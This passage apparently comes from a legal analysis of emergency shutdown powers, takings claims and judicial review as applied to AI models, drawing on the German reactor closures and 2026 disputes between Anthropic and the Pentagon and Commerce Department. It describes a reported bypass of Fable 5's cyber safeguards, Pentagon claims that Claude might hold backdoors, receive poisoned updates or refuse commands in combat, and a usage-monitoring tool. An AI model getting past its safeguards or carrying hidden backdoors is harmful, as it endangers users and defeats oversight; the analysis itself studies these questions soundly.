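The ruling is fairly narrow. The government can still withhold classified evidence, which may matter most, as Jones Day (2014) points out. The court sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified material and respond, but did not decide whether the wind farms were a threat. JD Supra notes that Ralls had a property interest because it completed the purchase before the review began, while most buyers notify CFIUS first. A developer whose model is already on sale is in a similar position to Ralls, but one still waiting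 for a discretionary license would have a weaker claim. In 2026, judges twice considered whether the government had given Anthropic due process.

### The German reactors that closed without a hearing

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on March 11, 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided that Germany's oldest reactors should shut down for a three-month safety review. The German states issue such orders, so on March 16 the federal environment ministry sent them a legal justification to use. Two days later, the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to shut down reactor A at its Biblis plant and not to restart reactor B, which was already off for maintenance.

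German administrative law also has an emergency exception. Freistaat Bayern's *BayVwVfG* requires an agency to let people comment before it restricts their rights, but the agency can skip this step if an immediate decision seems necessary because of imminent danger or the public interest. Other German states have much the same rules.

RWE shut down reactor A at once and sued on April 1. Power Magazine reports that RWE was the only utility to challenge the order. Hesse's administrative court ruled on February 27, 2013, that the closure had been unlawful on two grounds, each sufficient on its own. According to the state parliament's inquiry report, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016), the state had not properly heard RWE, and it had also failed to meet the legal conditions for a shutdown, misused its discretion and imposed a disproportionate measure.

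Hesse appealed, and a federal court rejected the appeal on December 20, 2013 (date from Gärditz, *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*). The judges called the lack of consultation "a substantial procedural error" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*).

RWE won its case too late to run the reactors again. Hesse's orders had expired in June 2011, and a new law closed both reactors permanently that August. RWE could seek only compensation, and it claimed €235 million for lost profits and extra costs during the three-month shutdown, according to Clean Energy Wire.

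A rival utility, EnBW, had obeyed a similar order without suing and later claimed €261 million. A court in Bonn dismissed the claim in 2016. German law does not generally let an owner accept an unlawful order and then claim compensation from the state (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). EnBW had doubted the order's legality in an April 2011 press release that also announced it would not sue, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*. A lawsuit would have automatically suspended the order, so the company could have kept its reactors running. In the United States, suing does not automatically suspend a closure order.

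Unlike EnBW, RWE had challenged its shutdown order in court, but it never got a ruling on its damages either. In December 2016, the utilities dropped about 20 lawsuits as part of a deal that limited their liability for nuclear waste. Clean Energy Wire's *Utilities relinquish compensation claims* (2016) cites an estimate that they gave up €600 million to €800 million in claims over the three-month shutdown.

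### What would count as an emergency for an AI model

If an American court applied the standard from *Hodel* to an AI model, it would ask whether the model could do serious harm before the developer could fix it. A model that was helping intruders disable hospital computers would easily meet that standard, and officials could order it offline without holding a hearing first.

A worrying test result is a harder case. Suppose government evaluators find that a public model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. The model may not have been misused yet, but someone could misuse it during a week of hearings. The Chicago poultry posed the same problem, because people might have been harmed while the parties argued. A developer, however, has more ways to contain the danger than the warehouse did. It could block questions about viruses or limit access to vetted customers. If either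 step would keep the public safe for a few days, officials would have less reason to skip the hearing.

An accident involving another company's model would be a weaker basis for an emergency order. Nothing had changed at the German reactors after Fukushima, and the Bonn court held that the plants' age and a reassessment of the risk did not show a specific possibility of harm. German rulings do not bind American judges, but *Hodel* also approved emergency orders aimed at a specific danger. Officials would need to explain why the second model probably had the same fault. They would also struggle to claim an emergency over a flaw they had known about for months.

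An agency is probably more likely to make a mistake about an AI model than about a mine full of methane, because evaluators have less experience with AI models and their results can depend on how they question the model. A developer might need only a few hours to show that the evaluators had tested an outdated version, so an agency could often allow a short written reply even if it could not wait for a full hearing. Twelve hours' notice might expose an error and would make the order much easier to defend in court.

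Customers would probably have no right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government planned to stop paying for care at a nursing home that it considered substandard. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing first, even though they might have to move, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A court would likely treat a hospital that relied on a model the same way.

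### When the government has to pay

A closure can be lawful and still entitle the owner to money. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Building a road across a farm is clearly a taking. A closure is harder to classify because the government usually acquires nothing and may only be removing a hazard.

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), a Virginia official ordered landowners to cut down their red cedars, which carried a fungus that damaged nearby apple orchards. The owners received nothing for the lost value of the trees, although they had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court reasoned that the state had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples, and could choose to protect the crop that mattered more to the public.

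The Court had reached a different result six years earlier in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922). Pennsylvania had banned coal mining that would make the ground collapse under people's homes. A coal company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine underneath, and the buyers had accepted the risk. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far", and he thought this one did. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the law only banned a dangerous use of land.

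Both states were trying to prevent harm, so this purpose alone cannot explain why only the coal company won. In 1987, the Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania law 5–4, partly because coal companies could still mine most of their coal.

*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) set a firmer rule for land. After David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, South Carolina barred him from building houses on them. The Court held that a state must compensate the owner if it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government could order its removal without compensating the owner, even if the land had no other productive use.

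When a closure leaves the owner with something of value, as most do, courts consider the economic impact, how far the government upset the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of its action. The coal companies in *Hodel* also brought a takings claim, but it failed because they had not identified any particular property that the law had taken. Compensation is especially hard to win for short closures. In 2002, the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a 45-day AI shutdown would probably not be one either.

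### Why a claim for money rarely stops the order

Rose Mary Knick owned farmland in Pennsylvania that, according to her township, contained a small graveyard. A local ordinance required her to let the public visit it during the day. Under a 1985 precedent, she had to seek compensation in state court before bringing a federal takings claim. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court overruled that precedent and let owners take such claims directly to federal court.

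The Court assured governments that this change would not lead to many injunctions against their regulations. The Constitution allows the government to take property as long as it pays, so a judge ordinarily has no reason to block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterward. Owners with claims above $10,000 against the federal government generally go to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which usually awards money rather than ordering agencies to reverse their decisions.

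A strong compensation claim can weaken a request to suspend the order, because a judge is less likely to treat lost income as irreparable harm if the government may have to compensate the owner for it.

The owner also has to choose which argument to pursue first. In a takings claim, the owner assumes that the government had the authority to close the facility and seeks compensation, while in a suit to block the order, the owner argues that the closure was unlawful. Federal law generally bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the owner has a suit over the same facts pending in another court. An owner who wants to reopen therefore usually fights the order first, but must still seek compensation before the six-year deadline.

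### What Germany paid for its nuclear phase-out

In 2010, Germany's parliament let the country's reactors produce more electricity than an earlier phase-out had allowed. In 2011, after Fukushima, it passed a law that withdrew this allowance and set closing dates for all the reactors, the last at the end of 2022. RWE, E.ON and Vattenfall challenged the law. According to Clean Energy Wire, they could have claimed more than €15 billion if they had won completely.

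On December 6, 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It did not consider the phase-out an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the companies' property. Parliament could also withdraw the 2010 extension without compensation, a point the environment minister stressed (Bundesumweltministerium, *Hendricks*, 2016).

The court found two defects in the law, which the settlement contract summarizes (Deutscher Bundestag, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*, 2021). First, the law gave companies no compensation for wasted investments they had made in their plants between October 28, 2010, and March 16, 2011, because they trusted the extension. Second, the new closing dates kept RWE and Vattenfall from fully using, in their own plants, their older rights to produce certain amounts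 of electricity.

Parliament tried to fix the law in 2018, but the court ruled in September 2020 that the amendment had never taken effect and would not have solved the problem even if it had. The government settled with four utilities in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion, ten years after Fukushima. Nuclear Engineering International lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON.

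Most of RWE's share, about €860 million, was for 25.9 million megawatt-hours that it could no longer produce, at €33.22 each. RWE (2021) expected another €20 million for wasted investments. In return, the utilities ended all their lawsuits over the phase-out, and the closing dates did not change.

Governments sometimes pay a company to give up its rights without a final court ruling. In August 2026, RWE (2026) announced a $1.22 billion settlement with the U.S. Department of the Interior, under which the company gave up offshore wind leases near New York, California and Louisiana. An AI developer would have fewer rights to sell in such a deal if it held no government lease or license.

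### Whether an AI model is protected property

A developer's most valuable property would probably be the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training and needs in order to run. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Secret weights would seem to qualify, but the argument would be much weaker for weights that anyone can download.

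The strength of a compensation claim would depend on what the government did with the weights. If the government seized them for its own use, the developer would have a strong claim. The Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay when it takes personal property, in that case raisins, just as it must for land. If the government ordered the developer to delete the weights because they were dangerous, it would rely on *Miller* and the Chicago poultry case. An order to stop offering the model would be less drastic, since the developer would keep the weights and might still use them for research.

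If the shutdown made the weights worthless, the developer would cite *Lucas*, but Scalia distinguished land from personal property in that opinion. He wrote that owners of goods should know that new regulation might make their goods economically worthless, at least if they can profit from the goods only by selling them. A court could easily take the same view of software. The government might have more trouble proving that existing nuisance law already prohibited the model, because courts have no long history of deciding which AI systems are nuisances.

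Lost revenue would be even harder to recover. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court rejected a takings claim by traders whom the government had barred from selling artifacts made with eagle feathers. The traders could keep the artifacts, and the Court called the loss of future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim. A developer that lost $200 million in sales during a month's shutdown would therefore probably not be compensated for it, though a judge would still consider the loss when deciding how much of a hearing the developer was owed.

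The developer's best argument might be that the government had encouraged its investment. Monsanto had a claim for data it submitted to regulators while federal law promised to keep its trade secrets confidential, but not for data submitted when there was no such promise. The German utilities likewise recovered money they spent while relying on the 2010 extension. A developer that trained a model under a five-year federal license would have a better claim than one that released a model while Congress was debating shutdown powers.

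## How closely judges examine the government's reasons

An owner who loses at a hearing can still argue in court that the officials' reasons were too weak to support the order. Judges usually ask whether officials had the legal power to act, considered the evidence and explained their decision, rather than deciding for themselves whether the facility is dangerous. They examine some of these questions more closely than others. In 2026 one federal court found the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic baseless, and 29 days later another found "ample support" for it.

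### Where judges defer to officials

The APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The leading case on those words, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a federal rule that would have required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency withdrew the rule because it expected most carmakers to choose belts that drivers could detach, which might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags.

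Under *State Farm*, an agency also acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, contradicts its own evidence or gives an explanation too implausible to reflect expert judgment. Judges look at the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. An agency that closes a whole chemical plant over one faulty tank should therefore explain at the time why closing only the tank would not be enough.

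Judges defer most to scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), the NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in a permanent repository would release no radiation. All eight participating justices upheld this optimistic assumption because the NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty and used the assumption only for a limited purpose. The Court said judges must generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". A forecast of what criminals could do with an AI model looks like this kind of prediction, at least if the agency has tested the model and employs people who understand the results.

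For forty years, judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They might still defer to an agency on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but not on whether "imminent hazard" in the agency's statute covers a model that nobody has yet misused.

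Courts also want clear authority from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court blocked the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2021 partly for this reason. Health officials had based the ban on a 1944 law that mentions fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court doubted that Congress had meant to give them control over much of the rental market. An agency that used an old product-safety law to shut down a leading AI model would probably face the same objection. Congress could remove the objection by passing a law that explicitly grants the power.

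Judges are more cautious about second-guessing officials who invoke national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries and largely accepted the President's assessment of the risk. But the Court said in 2010 that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and it sometimes rejects an official explanation as contrived. It did so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the Commerce Secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had decided to add the question before he found that reason.

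### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

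The next day President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted his own, directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed a formal determination under two statutes, and the Department then ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

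These actions barred government use and contracts but did not shut a model down, and businesses and ordinary users kept their access to Claude. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity came closest to a closure order, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of the computing power that runs Claude, are also defense contractors. But the Department's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban and did not defend it.

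Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction against all three actions but delayed its effect for seven days so the government could appeal. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Lin had left the Department free to switch to another supplier by lawful means, which may have made the injunction easier for the government to accept.

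The other court, the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They were more concerned that a stay would make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. They had not yet considered whether the exclusion was lawful, but they sped up the case because Anthropic had raised substantial objections.

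Under the two interim rulings, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could still use Claude, and defense contractors could use it for work outside those contracts, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

On August 27, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She rejected only the claim that the President had exceeded his own powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. This time she refused to grant the seven-day delay the government requested, because the government had obeyed her earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

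In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the request. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold pending the D.C. Circuit's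 decision, and by early December there was no sign of an appeal against Lin's final judgment.

### Why one exclusion produced two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". They define the risk differently and send challengers to different courts.

| | Section 3252 (enacted after 2010 hearings on military technology) | Section 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
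|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, except in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier sues | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

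Anthropic could not combine the cases, because the 2018 law bars every other court from reviewing an exclusion under it. Only Lin considered the February posts by Trump and Hegseth, and her ruling for Anthropic canceled one designation but left the other in place. An agency that cited two statutes when ordering an AI model offline could split a challenge in the same way, and the developer might have to win both cases before restarting the model.

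Yang reports in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, an article in the Chinese financial press, that the D.C. Circuit majority did not think it was contradicting Lin about the word "risk", since the definitions differ. That is a fair explanation for part of the disagreement, but both courts also ruled on due process and free speech, where the Constitution sets the same limits whichever statute an official cites.

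### Was there time to hear Anthropic first?

Lin found no emergency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have refused any suspicious update while it heard from Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had just described the company in a memo as an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin held that the chance to ask for reconsideration afterward did not replace notice, because the government had shown no reason to hurry.

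The D.C. Circuit majority held that notice afterward was enough. The 2018 law lets officials delay notice when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The majority found that the Department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given the company a fair chance to answer. The Department kept the exclusion after reconsidering it, and Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court combined with the first in June.

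Lin's view seems stronger on the need for speed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. If the Department could tolerate the product for that long, it could probably have waited a few days for a written reply. The long phase-out does not prove that the danger was imaginary, because an army at war cannot replace its software overnight.

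A reply from Anthropic might have changed the decision, because Lin found that Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which the company could easily have corrected. She also relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence before labeling it a Chinese military company, much as officials should have done for the wind farm company Ralls. The Anthropic ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai* unless the urgency was real.

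### Must a supply chain risk involve bad intent?

Lin read the older law as aimed at covert attacks. Congress had worried about hidden malicious code, and the word "adversary" does not naturally describe a supplier that states its terms openly and offers to help the customer switch to a competitor. If an IT company became an adversary by insisting on contract terms, she reasoned, the statute would hardly limit the Secretary.

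She also found that the Department had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. The Department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. As in *State Farm*, officials had failed to examine an obvious alternative, which was simply to end the contracts.

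The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law as not requiring bad intent. It defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it could control a product in a way that denied the military some uses of it.

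Henderson thought the majority had read these words out of context. They appear beside "sabotage" and "maliciously", and she concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". At the May hearing she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

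The majority's reading has a practical justification. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. If a soldier's software won't carry out a command, the supplier's good intentions don't make the soldier any better off. But nearly all commercial software comes with limits on its use. If an enforceable limit is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the Secretary can exclude almost any supplier whose terms he considers unreasonable. Under Henderson's narrower reading, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company whose terms it disliked.

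Both courts interpreted the statutes for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires. That did not help Anthropic in Washington, where the judges read the law as broadly as the government did. *Loper Bright* only moves the choice of interpretation to the judge, though owners sometimes treat it as a protection against regulators. Congress could settle such arguments in a shutdown law by stating whether officials must show that the developer did something wrong or only that the model is dangerous.

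### Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for speaking?

A government may not punish a company for criticizing it. To win a retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

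Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the officials' words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for about two years under the same two restrictions and had given it a high security clearance. The first threat to designate the company came only after newspapers had reported on the dispute.

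The government replied that the problem was the contract. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's January order that every AI contract allow "any lawful use" gives this view some support. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary company that sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service on condition that the animals survive. If the service stops buying the traps because it wants to kill the animals, it has not obviously punished anyone's speech.

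The contract explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude. It explains much less well why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Treasury had to stop, or why a company that sold boots to the army could not use Claude for its payroll. Lin, unlike the D.C. Circuit, was reviewing those broader measures, which may account for some of the difference between the two courts. The Department's lawyers also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model no matter what contract it signed. She took this as a concession that agreeing to the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

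At oral argument, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, though Lin thought it clearly would.

An agency that shuts down an AI model for safety reasons could face the same claim, because the heads of AI companies often comment on AI policy. The agency would be well placed to answer it if its test results predated the dispute and it had treated companies that had similar results but had not spoken out the same way. The claim is much harder to answer if officials have insulted the company on social media.

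### What the judges knew about the technology

Michael's four-page memo was the Pentagon's entire written case. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat, and he described the model as a "black box" that might contain hidden backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this. He finished the memo on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation.

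Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said that a model running on Pentagon systems does not change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what military users type. A monitoring tool scores users' requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. To update Claude, they said, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone can use it.

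The government offered no evidence against this. On March 17 Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude, but his declaration a week later left the claim out. The government's lawyers later argued only that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update, and they accepted that its technology was no riskier than any other company's black-box model. The only remaining difference was the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin did not think was enough.

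Judges reviewing an agency decision normally consider only the agency's file. Lin made a limited exception for the Ramasamy declaration because the file did not explain the technology and the evidence suggested that the official reasons were a pretext. An agency that wants to keep a developer's evidence out of court should therefore explain the technology competently in its own file.

In April the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Its September ruling relied on what Anthropic does before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and blocks some tasks, such as making biological weapons. The majority noted that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that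 Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the risk that Claude might refuse a task in a crisis.

The two courts could therefore accept the same technical facts and still disagree. Anthropic cannot remotely switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude, but it has already influenced what that copy will refuse to do. Lin was asking whether Anthropic would commit sabotage, so remote access mattered most to her. The D.C. Circuit was asking whether the product would do what the customer wanted. A court has to know what the statute means by danger before it hears experts on whether a model is dangerous.

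A dispute over a shutdown order would probably be harder to decide, because the judge would have to assess a forecast, such as whether a model will help someone cause a disaster next month. An engineer can check whether Anthropic is currently able to alter a copy of Claude on a military server. Suppose government evaluators report that a model gave usable instructions for a dangerous virus in 3 out of 1,000 attempts, and the developer's experts say the instructions would fail in a laboratory. A judge with a week to decide has no good way to settle that disagreement, and under *Baltimore Gas* would probably defer to the agency if it had described its tests and admitted their limits.

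The developer usually knows much more about its model than the government does. That helped Anthropic in California, because nobody in the Pentagon could contradict its staff's declarations. A judge should be warier of such declarations when the public's safety depends on them, since the signers' employer has billions of dollars at stake. An agency can close this gap only if it has its own evaluators and enough access to the model to test it. Otherwise a court might lift a justified shutdown because only the developer had brought evidence.

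Lin also gave weight to the government's failure to identify any harm after five months under her injunction. That is a reasonable way to test a claim that a supplier is about to commit sabotage, but it would be unsafe to apply to the risk of a rare catastrophe. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each month, there would still be about a 95 percent chance of five months without one, so the absence of harm would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

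If Anthropic cannot turn off a copy of Claude on a Pentagon server, as its evidence indicates, ordering the company to shut Claude down would not stop that copy. The government would have to give a separate order to whoever runs the server.

### The free-speech defense and the TikTok case

A developer could also argue that shutting down its model silences speech, namely what the model produces. This argument is much less settled than the retaliation claim, which concerned what Anthropic's leaders had said.

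The developer would compare its training choices to an editor's choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's rules for selecting and arranging posts as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether that would hold if the company left the judgment to an AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared at that stage to call a chatbot's output speech. Users also have a claim, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive information.

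Anthropic has a better argument than most developers that its model expresses something, because it trains Claude on written principles and describes them as the model's values. The D.C. Circuit relied on the same training to find that Anthropic controls what Claude will do. A developer that tells a court its model expresses the developer's own values should expect the government to quote that statement in later cases.

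The nearest precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which concerned a law that could have shut down a service with about 170 million American users. The 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10 and upheld the law a week later without dissent.

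The justices assumed that the law restricted speech, but found that it did so because Congress was worried that China could collect Americans' personal data, not because of what people were saying. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test that requires an important government purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and forbids restricting substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok suggested milder measures, such as limits on sharing data, but the Court let the government choose, partly because years of negotiations over such measures had failed.

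An order to stop a model because it breaks into computer networks would probably fit this reasoning well, since the danger comes from what the model does, much as TikTok's came from the data it collected. But an order based on the model's answers about an election would almost certainly face strict scrutiny, which such orders rarely survive.

Instructions for making a virus fall between these cases because the information itself is dangerous. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than it did in *TikTok* and still let Congress forbid expert advice to terrorist groups. An agency could probably defend an order to block instructions for making a virus. It would have more difficulty defending an order to shut down the entire model if a filter would work, because a shutdown would also cut off people who use the model to write letters or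 check their code.

*TikTok* is still a weaker precedent for an agency than it looks. Congress had named the app in a statute after long study, and the app's owner was subject to a foreign adversary's laws. The justices also stressed that their ruling was narrow. An American developer facing an order from one agency could reasonably ask for closer review, especially if the agency left similar models running. The Court allowed Congress to single out TikTok because of China's influence over it and the amount of data it held, but Lin found no comparable reason to single out Anthropic.

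Despite the Court's quick ruling, TikTok went offline for only a few hours. On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended that period several times while negotiating a sale, and Americans kept using the app.

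## The June 2026 directive that took two AI models offline

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred it from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. Fable was back by July 1. A customer had sued in the meantime, but Anthropic and the government resolved the matter, and no court decided whether the order was lawful.

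### The bypass and the withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks and other dangerous tasks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

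The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way past Fable's safeguards and the government learned of it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

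Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the few flaws Fable found were minor and already known. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

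If Anthropic is right, taking Fable offline removed little danger, since an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Fable was Mythos with added safeguards, and Anthropic itself rated Mythos above every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials therefore had some reason to worry that a better bypass might give attackers more of that ability.

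Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In it, he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a later lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

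Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the terms "should circumstances change". He lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models and computing power for testing them. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The center may not have used such strong terms, but that finding is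 hard to reconcile with an emergency over the old safeguards.

### How one letter bound the company at once

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a license before sending sensitive goods, software or technology to foreigners. The department normally does this through published rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can also send an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The bureau does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that these letters also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

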